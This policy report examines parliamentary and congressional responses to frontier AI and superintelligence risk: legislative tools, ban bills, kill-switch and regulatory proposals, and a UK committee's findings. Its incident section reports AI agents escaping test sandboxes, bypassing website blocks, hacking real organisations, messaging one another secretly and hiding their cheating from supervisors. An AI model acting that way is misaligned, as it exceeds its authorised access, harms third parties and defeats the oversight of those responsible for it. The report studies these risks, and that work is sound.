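# How national parliaments are responding to the risks of frontier and superintelligent AI

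## What legislatures can do about advanced AI

Since 2024, members of national legislatures have held hearings, signed cross-party statements and introduced bills about the danger that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. This activity is most visible in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments have mostly preferred existing law, voluntary testing of new models and strategies that promote investment. Legislators who want to go further have several tools, from written questions to full bills, but in Canada and the United Kingdom ministers control the strongest ones.

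### Frontier AI, superintelligence and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Because the most capable models keep changing, people who draft laws look for measurable criteria to define which ones a law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, is typical. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026), it would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

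Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, and bills define it in different ways. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Political debate often conflates the two. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), for example, describes superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that campaigners believe could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. But a system could be better than people at almost everything and still remain under human control, while a much weaker system could escape it in some narrow setting, so a law written to address one of these dangers could miss the other.

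Some legislators treat advanced AI as a security matter, mainly because of hacking. A model that can find and exploit software flaws endangers anyone who runs that software, whether a criminal is directing the model or nobody is. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned in an August 2026 letter that gaps in testing could allow a future model to "compromise critical infrastructure, financial systems, or sensitive data". The Kill Switch Act, which is based on the same worry, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Treating AI as a security problem has a practical advantage, since governments already accept that they must prepare for attacks that have not happened yet.

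### The incidents of 2026

Until July 2026, legislators who worried about loss of control could point mostly to forecasts and laboratory experiments. That month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI's researchers later found the models had been using an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

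Anthropic reviewed its records and on 30 July disclosed three incidents involving its Claude models, later adding a fourth from January. In each case, testers had set Claude a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models then broke into real organisations' systems. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent had found and used an unknown flaw to get out. The difference matters for legislation because rules for running test sites properly would probably have prevented the Meta and Anthropic incidents, but might well not have prevented OpenAI's.

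Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation it judged them more harshly, finding that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly continued their task. It also found that they had not tried to hide what they had done and had no goals beyond the exercise. None of this amounts to loss of control as defined above, because the companies still held the models and could switch them off. The delays are more troubling, because nobody can restrain a system whose behaviour they have not noticed, and Anthropic took until August to find an intrusion from January.

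Governments then learned that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had been operating on their websites too. The most serious case was in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent looking up statistics during an internal test was blocked by a reporting portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way around the blocks. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reported that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company discovered the incident in August and notified Australian officials on 10 September, a delay that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "way too long".

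The evidence from North America is weaker. OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had collected public information from sites belonging to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that it had found no sign of a compromise. Transluce, an independent research lab, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department site, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Days later, Transluce described failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada, the national archive, in May and June. It would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, and Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) quoted Canada's cyber security centre as saying it had no indication that government systems had been compromised. Breese lists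 Australia, Canada and the United States as targets of cyberattacks on government bodies, but only Australia has a confirmed intrusion.

On 8 September, between the company disclosures and the government ones, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (research on making AI systems behave as intended), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning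 superintelligence.

Critics replied that the AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and encourage rules that favour incumbents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that charge and conceded that outsiders cannot verify such warnings, but urged members of Congress to take them seriously. A resignation is weak evidence of how likely extinction is, but it is better evidence of what people inside the companies believe, and that was enough to change the political mood.

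### From a written question to a government bill

A written question is the easiest tool to use, and any member can ask one. In the British House of Commons, UK Parliament explains, members can by convention expect an answer within seven days, though no rule sets a deadline. A member who wants a firmer date can ask a "named day" question, with at least two days' notice and a limit of five a day. Ministers miss those dates too. When an MP asked in March 2026 what members could do about this, the Leader of the House, Alan Campbell, said he expected timely answers and pointed to the committee that monitors departments' performance (*Written Questions*, 2026). In Canada, a member can request an answer within 45 days, and a missed deadline sends the matter to a committee. Neither parliament can make the answer informative, but the member does get the government's position on the record, in words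 a minister has approved.

Members can also make a public statement, alone or together. The standard British form is the early day motion, a motion of up to 250 words with no date set for debate. Members sign these motions to show support, but the number of signatures does not affect whether a debate follows. According to UK Parliament's *What are Early day motions?*, only six or seven in an average session get more than 200 signatures, in a House of 650, and most get one or two. Cross-party open letters work in much the same way in both countries. The government does not have to reply to a statement, which makes it formally weaker than a written question. Its political force comes from showing ministers how many members, and from which parties, might vote for something stronger.

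A committee inquiry takes longer and produces more. The committee picks its subject, calls witnesses, including company executives and officials, and publishes recommendations. The British government normally replies within two months, and a Canadian committee can require a reply within 120 days. The government has to reply but may reject every recommendation. The governing party's strength also affects inquiries, because committee seats broadly follow the balance of the parties. A government with a majority in the Commons will usually have a majority on the committee.

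Debates bring a minister to the chamber. The Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* sets out the British routes. Any backbencher (a member with no government or opposition front-bench post) can lead the half-hour debate that closes each day, on any topic. A member can also apply for an emergency debate on an urgent matter, and an AI agent inside a government database would be a plausible subject. If the Speaker allows the application, the member has three minutes to argue for it, and if the House agrees, a debate of up to three hours generally follows within 24 hours. The minister has to respond in public, which is uncomfortable, but even a lost vote on such a motion does not change the law.

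Legislators who are not ministers can propose changes to the law through private members' bills. These can go as far as an outright prohibition, as with the bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present in September 2026. Such bills usually have little chance of becoming law without government backing, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted, and members often propose them to raise awareness. The obstacle is time, because the Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and the government proposes the dates. A member can also win a slot on a Tuesday or Wednesday to speak for ten minutes in favour of introducing a bill, but the responsible minister sits in silence and the bill is not guaranteed a further stage. If debate on a bill has not been completed by the end of a Friday's business, a single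 member's objection stops it from going further that day. Bills that are still unfinished when the session ends fall.

Canadian backbenchers do somewhat better. A random draw sets the order of their bills, the House of Commons reserves an hour each sitting day for private members' business, and a member near the top of the list can expect a vote. The bills also survive the end of a session. In both countries, though, a bill that spends public money needs a minister's cooperation, and that would include a bill setting up an AI regulator.

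Some members attach their AI proposals to a bill that ministers already want to pass. The amendment is then debated in the government's parliamentary time, and ministers must accept it, offer their own version or find the votes to defeat it. British supporters of AI rules have tried this with the government's cyber security bill. An amendment has to fall within the bill's subject, so members depend on what ministers choose to legislate about, and a government with a solid majority can vote it down. The unelected House of Lords is often a better place to try, since governments usually lack a majority there. Opposition parties also gain leverage just before a general election, because ministers need their agreement to finish bills quickly and may have to give up a controversial clause to get it.

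A government bill is the strongest tool, but backbenchers cannot start one. Ministers draft it, announce it in the speech that opens a session, schedule each stage and usually have the votes to pass it. They can also decline to introduce one. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and there is no procedure to overrule him. Even after a bill becomes law, ministers often decide when its parts take effect.

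### Why ministers hold the timetable, and what they cannot sign

In Canada and the United Kingdom, the government sits in the legislature. The prime minister holds office with the support of the elected chamber, whose written rules, called standing orders, give government business priority on most days. In the UK, the Leader of the House, a minister, announces each Thursday what the Commons will do the following week. The government also draws up the calendar of sitting days. The House has to approve some of these arrangements by vote, but most of the members voting are those who keep the government in office. In Canada, a government House leader similarly manages the schedule. When no party has a majority, ministers need another party's help to win votes, but they still choose which of their bills come forward and when.

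Ministers do not normally sign early day motions because of collective responsibility, the convention that every minister publicly supports the government's policy or resigns. As w4mp's *Campaigning* points out, an early day motion generally calls on the government to do something, so a minister who signed one would be petitioning their own government. Amanda Solloway, then a junior British minister, told constituents that signing would likely breach the convention. Whips, who organise their party's votes, and the MPs who serve as ministers' parliamentary aides do not normally sign either. If a backbencher who has signed becomes a minister, their name is removed.

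An AI campaign's list of supporters therefore leaves out ministers, who could introduce a government bill. Their absence does not indicate their private views. The campaign is also most likely to lose the signatures of the governing-party backbenchers it would most like to recruit, those likely to be promoted.

### The United States

The US Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, so no ministers sit in Congress to introduce government bills as they do in Britain and Canada. A president who wants a law has to find a member to introduce it. Any senator or representative can introduce a bill on equal terms, and two from rival parties often do so together. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act this way within days of OpenAI's July disclosure. No convention stops a senior member of the president's party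 from signing on to such a bill.

Many bills in Congress still fail. Committee chairs, who come from the majority party, decide which bills get a hearing, and the majority's leaders decide which reach a vote. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, a power that British and Canadian backbenchers lack, but this seldom succeeds. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Members get around some of these obstacles by attaching proposals to legislation that Congress has to pass, especially the annual defence bill. Individual members can write to companies and departments, which may ignore them, while a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

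Because the US president can veto a bill only after Congress passes it, a bipartisan bill can get further without the government's support in the United States than it could in Britain or Canada. To become law, it still needs either the president's consent or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hinder American competitiveness in AI.

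## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

The most far-reaching proposal before legislators would make building superintelligence a crime. Two bills that would do this appeared in September 2026. Alex Sobel brought his to the House of Commons on 8 September. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released theirs in Washington on 23 September.

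### The argument

Supporters in the two countries differ in emphasis, but their reasoning has the same steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that nobody knows how to control.
2. If such a system escaped control, people might never be able to undo the harm.
3. Companies that are racing each other will not hold back voluntarily.
4. The law should therefore forbid the attempt, and governments should seek the same prohibition abroad.

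There is little doubt that companies want to build superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs the British parliament's all-party group on AI, called it "the explicit goal of major AI companies" in a January debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). No one has a proven way to control it. Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and Anthropic's head of alignment science has said that the company has no plan yet for aligning such a system. The dispute is about whether researchers will find a method in time. If they might, the current lack of one supports a ban that lasts until they do, which is weaker than the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

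The American sponsors cite the summer's incidents as evidence that control of AI is already weakening. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents were involved in July, that they exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This shows that a leading company failed to keep its present systems within limits, though it was not a full loss of control. Supporters infer that companies would do worse with more capable systems.

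Supporters want to ban building superintelligence, not only misusing it, because they argue that the harm could be irreversible. Legislators can tighten the rules on most dangerous products after an accident, but that approach fails if people cannot recover from the first serious one. Sobel described superintelligence as "an entity in its own right", able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He said it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". Sanders has compared the danger to the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic, but these comparisons are weak support for an argument that depends on irreversible harm, because societies recovered from both kinds of event.

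If the harm would be permanent, the case for a ban can hold even if the likelihood of that harm is quite uncertain. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent could still support a ban, provided they thought most of AI's benefits were available without superintelligence.

Sanders's office cites the companies' own promises of voluntary restraint. Meta said last year that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to keep these promises. That charge is hard to prove, because the promises were conditional and a company can reply that the conditions have not been met. But each company decides for itself whether they have been met, while its rivals continue development. Casar told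 reporters that relying on firms' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

Some employees of AI companies also support prohibition. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the American bill. Scholz, who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. A legal ban would remove one reason for employees and executives to keep developing superintelligence against their own judgement, since every competitor in the same country would have to stop too.

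Supporters do not expect a national ban to be enough. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

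### Alex Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced his bill under the ten-minute procedure for backbenchers, in a motion that UK Parliament (2026) listed as "Artificial superintelligence". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's title as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill and its stated purpose as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers have declined to support the bill but are exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

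Some coverage, including Figueiredo's and Pinsent Masons', calls Sobel's bill the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. That is the title of a much longer draft that ControlAI wrote with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. A member can introduce a ten-minute bill with only a title and a short description of its purpose, and supply the clauses later. Sobel's stated purpose matches the opening of ControlAI's draft almost word for word, so the draft is a good guide to what his supporters want. The clauses described below come from that draft, and those in Sobel's bill may differ.

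ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is closer to a definition of loss of control, since it does not require the system to be cleverer than people. It would be an offence to develop such a system, or facilitate its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Deploying or operating one would be a separate offence.

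Under the draft, a person charged with intentional development could not plead that they hoped to produce benefits, that they had followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline to other research. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so the British state could not build a superintelligence of its own. The draft provides no licence for developers who believe they have solved the control problem, so Parliament would have to change the law before they could proceed.

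Most of the draft's practical effect would come from its rules on precursors, the capabilities and activities that could lead to superintelligence. The home secretary could designate large suppliers of AI computing power, though the draft sets no ceiling on that power. Designated suppliers would have to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. They would also have to report their total capacity and the share going to their biggest customers. Any supplier who suspected that a customer was committing an offence would have to tell the government.

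The draft lists four dangerous skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons

Under the draft, an AI system has one of these skills only if it can use that skill without meaningful human direction. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July arguably met that test for hacking, so these provisions would affect today's frontier AI as well as any future superintelligence.

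Deliberately and materially improving such a skill would count as facilitating superintelligence, though having the skill would not in itself be an offence. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving these skills by accident. They would screen training data, avoid rewarding the behaviour during training and watch for other abilities that might also improve the listed ones. Before imposing these rules, the home secretary would have to show Parliament how each precaution reduces a specific risk and why the package restricts no more than it needs to. The home secretary would then review that assessment at least every six months.

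The draft is strictest on automated AI research. It would make it an offence to pursue AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that they shape its aims or methods without a person approving each major stage beforehand. A company could presumably still use AI to write code for experiments that its staff had designed and approved, but it could not let AI run the research programme. Jacob Coxon accused his former employers of racing towards this kind of self-improvement.

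Under the draft, individuals could face life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if the offence continued. Courts would also order the destruction of the model, its training data and the hardware used to build it, unless investigators needed them as evidence. Employees who took part could be guilty too, but the draft protects whistleblowers and includes a scheme for people who report their own accidents.

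Inspectors could enter a company's premises, though not private homes, and test its AI systems themselves. They could bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass later tests. The home secretary could suspend an activity that seemed likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence. A separate emergency power would apply even to a developer who had broken no rules, if one of the listed skills was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. An emergency order could last six months, and the home secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. Anyone who ignored the order could face two years in prison.

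These are broad powers, and the drafting still needs work. For example, the clause on penalties for ignoring the required precautions refers to a subsection about reviewing the rules instead of the one that creates the offence.

The home secretary would have to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Britain would convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least twice a year, and work with governments including the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). An annual report to Parliament would describe progress, and the first would set out the government's negotiating aims. Ministers would also have to plan what the armed forces, police and intelligence services would do if somebody built a superintelligence anyway, and test those plans every six months.

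The law could not make other countries agree, but it would give members regular opportunities to ask ministers what they had tried. Sobel also wants the government to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an agreement. He wrote for PoliticsHome that delaying international talks increases the risk that people will be unable to control AI.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, wrote that they had introduced it, but Roll Call described it that day as an unveiled and still unnumbered proposal. Congress numbers bills when members formally introduce them, so it is unclear from the coverage whether they had done so. Sanders and Casar were the only named sponsors, one in each chamber. Before the text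 came out, Forkast, a trade news site, had reported that the bill had no cosponsors. With no Republican sponsor, it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti noted.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition seems to have narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, also included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Reports on the later text describe only systems that exceed human performance.

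Roll Call reported that Casar also highlighted the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, described self-modification as a warning sign. The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating in July, so a strict ban on systems that can deceive people could cover models companies already have.

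The bill would temporarily pause work on advanced AI systems as soon as it took effect. It defines these as systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in total. The pause would have no fixed length, ending once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president who disliked the law could not end the pause by leaving the department empty, and so would have a reason to staff it quickly. But a slow or divided administration could prolong the pause for years.

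The new department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. Companies would need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. If somebody built a superintelligence despite the ban, officials would supervise its destruction. This last task is hard to reconcile with the argument for the bill, since a system that officials could safely destroy would still be under human control. It makes most sense if officials discover the system early.

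**Penalties.** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", as the sponsors call it. This usually means that the state dissolves the company, but the sponsors' summary does not describe the procedure. Dissolution would be harsher than the fines in ControlAI's draft, which a very large company could survive, but the draft has a longer maximum prison sentence.

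US policy would be to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements.

### "Trust but verify"

Neither bill could impose a worldwide ban, so both depend on an agreement between countries that distrust one another. Supporters cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty signed by Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, each side declared its intermediate-range missiles, destroyed them and let the other side's inspectors check. Sanders pointed to the two leaders' talks when reporters asked about China, saying of a similar agreement, "I think we can do that again now."

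ControlAI's draft outlines an AI treaty under which all parties would prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The treaty would include enough verification, inspection and enforcement to give "a reasonable degree of assurance" that the parties were complying, and other states could join later. The outline leaves the details to negotiators, but the draft's domestic rules suggest what those details might be.

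Governments would probably declare computing power first, because advanced AI chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. A treaty could require each state to report where its largest clusters are, who uses them and for what, much as the draft would require British suppliers to do.

Inspectors would then check those declarations and test the models. The draft calls these visits "challenge inspections", a term also used in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member state to demand an inspection of another at short notice. For AI, this could mean foreign inspectors testing a country's most capable model, which may be both a trade secret and a potential cyberweapon. Governments would find that much harder to accept than having their chips counted.

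The draft gives the least detail on sanctions. It mentions enforcement and measures to induce countries outside the agreement to join, but specifies neither. The American bill's reference to export controls suggests one possibility, denying advanced chips to a country that cheats or refuses to take part. That would work only while a few countries dominate chip production, and it would be of little use against those countries.

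The comparison with missiles has limits, because people can copy a trained model onto a hard drive. Researchers can also find more efficient training methods that let a smaller, less visible cluster do the work of a large one. Verification might therefore catch a large, open violation but miss a small, secret one, and negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold above which a country must declare its computing power.

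Support for verification extends beyond those who want a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the two countries, but he declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill and said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

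### Lost benefits and rival states

Supporters of a ban do not deny that superintelligence could bring great benefits. Cerón Uribe, endorsing the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". It might cure diseases that human researchers cannot, and a law that prevents anyone from building it gives up that chance.

Supporters reply that people can have most of the benefits without the risk. Sobel told the Commons that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine, "but superintelligent AI is different". Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a ban would end AI research, but it is less convincing for the most capable general-purpose models, because the same abilities often serve good and bad ends. A model that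 gets better at finding bugs in software also gets better at finding ways to break into it. The American pause would stop work on every system above its computing threshold for an unknown length of time, including any that might have helped medical researchers.

The other main objection is that less careful countries would keep developing superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China.

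Supporters answer that nobody can win this race. If Sobel is right that a superintelligence would be "under no one's command", the country that builds it first gains nothing and endangers itself along with everyone else. Trump's argument assumes that the winner could use what it built. The disagreement about China is therefore largely about whether researchers will solve the control problem. People who expect them to succeed have reason to fear coming second, while those who don't have reason to want every country to stop.

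Even so, the supporters' answer does not fully meet the objection, because an uncontrollable system built in China would threaten Americans whether or not Congress had banned such systems at home. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation between the two countries. He and Casar would nevertheless pause American development before any agreement exists, and ControlAI likewise presents a British ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". They think a country that has already stopped can persuade others more easily, while their opponents think it would have given up its strongest leverage. Britain would give up less than the United States by going first, because fewer frontier developers work there, but for the same reason a British ban would do less to reduce the danger.

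## The case for binding rules on frontier developers

Other legislators who take the danger seriously would let companies keep building more capable AI, but would legally require them to test models before release, report serious incidents and answer to a regulator. The government could stop a model that proved dangerous. As of December 2026, neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress has passed such a law, though three American states have enacted some of these measures.

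### Neither a ban nor a promise

Binding rules would let officials decide about one model at a time, using evidence of what that model can do, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prohibit a whole kind of system in advance. Officials would not have to define a technology that does not yet exist, and developers could keep pursuing its benefits. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

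Supporters also argue that rules would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the Kill Switch Act to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicted that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a similar argument. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, but thinks people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The estimates cover all AI, though, and much of the gain might come from models far less capable than those that worry the committee.

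Supporters of binding rules distrust voluntary promises as much as supporters of a ban do. The committee names three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to a model before its release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. The last is the most serious, because testing achieves little if the developer can ignore the result. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat drafting one of the American bills, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself."

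Governments may also intervene without a suitable law. Lieu's office says the US Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. If officials are going to intervene anyway, Congress can at least decide who may do so, on what grounds, and how the company can object.

Some campaigners support both binding rules and a ban. ControlAI, which drafted the British prohibition, also endorsed the Kill Switch Act. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, called the bill a great step in the right direction but said the risk of extinction from superintelligence would need more work. Advocates of rules and advocates of a ban disagree about how much warning there will be. A regulator needs some evidence of danger before it can stop a model, so rules work only if worrying signs appear while people are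 still in control. The incidents of summer 2026 offer some hope of this, because companies found the problems while they still controlled the models. They offer less reassurance about a system that can hide its behaviour well enough to give no such sign.

### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons committee began taking evidence on 13 October 2026. Its first witnesses were former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It then heard from senior officials and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models by agreement with developers.

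Its report came out five weeks later, on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to Labour, the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the findings as opposition criticism. The committee found ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal power to demand access to a model.
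3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and a company's internal use of its own models are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse are insufficient.
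9. People harmed by AI have inadequate ways to obtain redress, and the rules on liability are inadequate too.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first gap affects most of the others, because a regulator cannot fairly halt a model for exceeding a limit that nobody has set. It is also the hardest to close. Parliament can set a reporting deadline without settling any deep question, but setting a limit on acceptable risk means deciding how much danger the public should bear in return for AI's benefits. The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must make this decision, not companies or scientists.

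The fourth gap matters because much of the risk now arises before a model reaches customers. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer did so during companies' own tests, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered them. Companies also use unreleased models for research. The AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

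Irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a dangerous model, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, and that most of the firms building the most advanced systems are based in the United States or China. A British power to halt deployment would therefore be stronger over models that British customers use through a company's servers than over models they have already downloaded.

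The committee wants an AI Safety Bill but does not expect one law to be enough. It suggests that five approaches may be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. Targeted rules cover dangers that legislators have already thought of, whereas a general duty would make developers responsible for looking for others. It would also leave developers less certain about how to comply, at least until a regulator or the courts had interpreted it.

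### Why the testers should not be the regulator

The committee prefers a British regulator that is separate from the AI Security Institute. Giving the institute legal powers would be the simplest option, since it already has the staff, the tools and working relationships with the main developers. But the committee stresses that the institute "is not a regulator", and that its work has depended on companies' cooperation and on its ability to attract talented people, both of which the committee wants to protect.

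An institute that could fine companies might lose some of that cooperation. A developer's engineers have good reason to show an outside researcher a strange or embarrassing failure if the researcher will help them understand it, but less reason if it may lead to a penalty. Some researchers who joined the institute to do science might also not want to spend their time on enforcement. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow.

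A separate regulator would have to either compete with the institute for the few people who know how to test a frontier model or rely on the institute's findings. If it relied on those findings, companies would soon realise that what they told the institute could reach the regulator, and might become just as guarded. The legal right of access that the committee wants would help, because the institute could then examine a model even if the developer was no longer willing to cooperate.

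The main American proposals would put much more in a single department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department, and three of the five bills below would put the new regulator there too.

### Five bills in Congress

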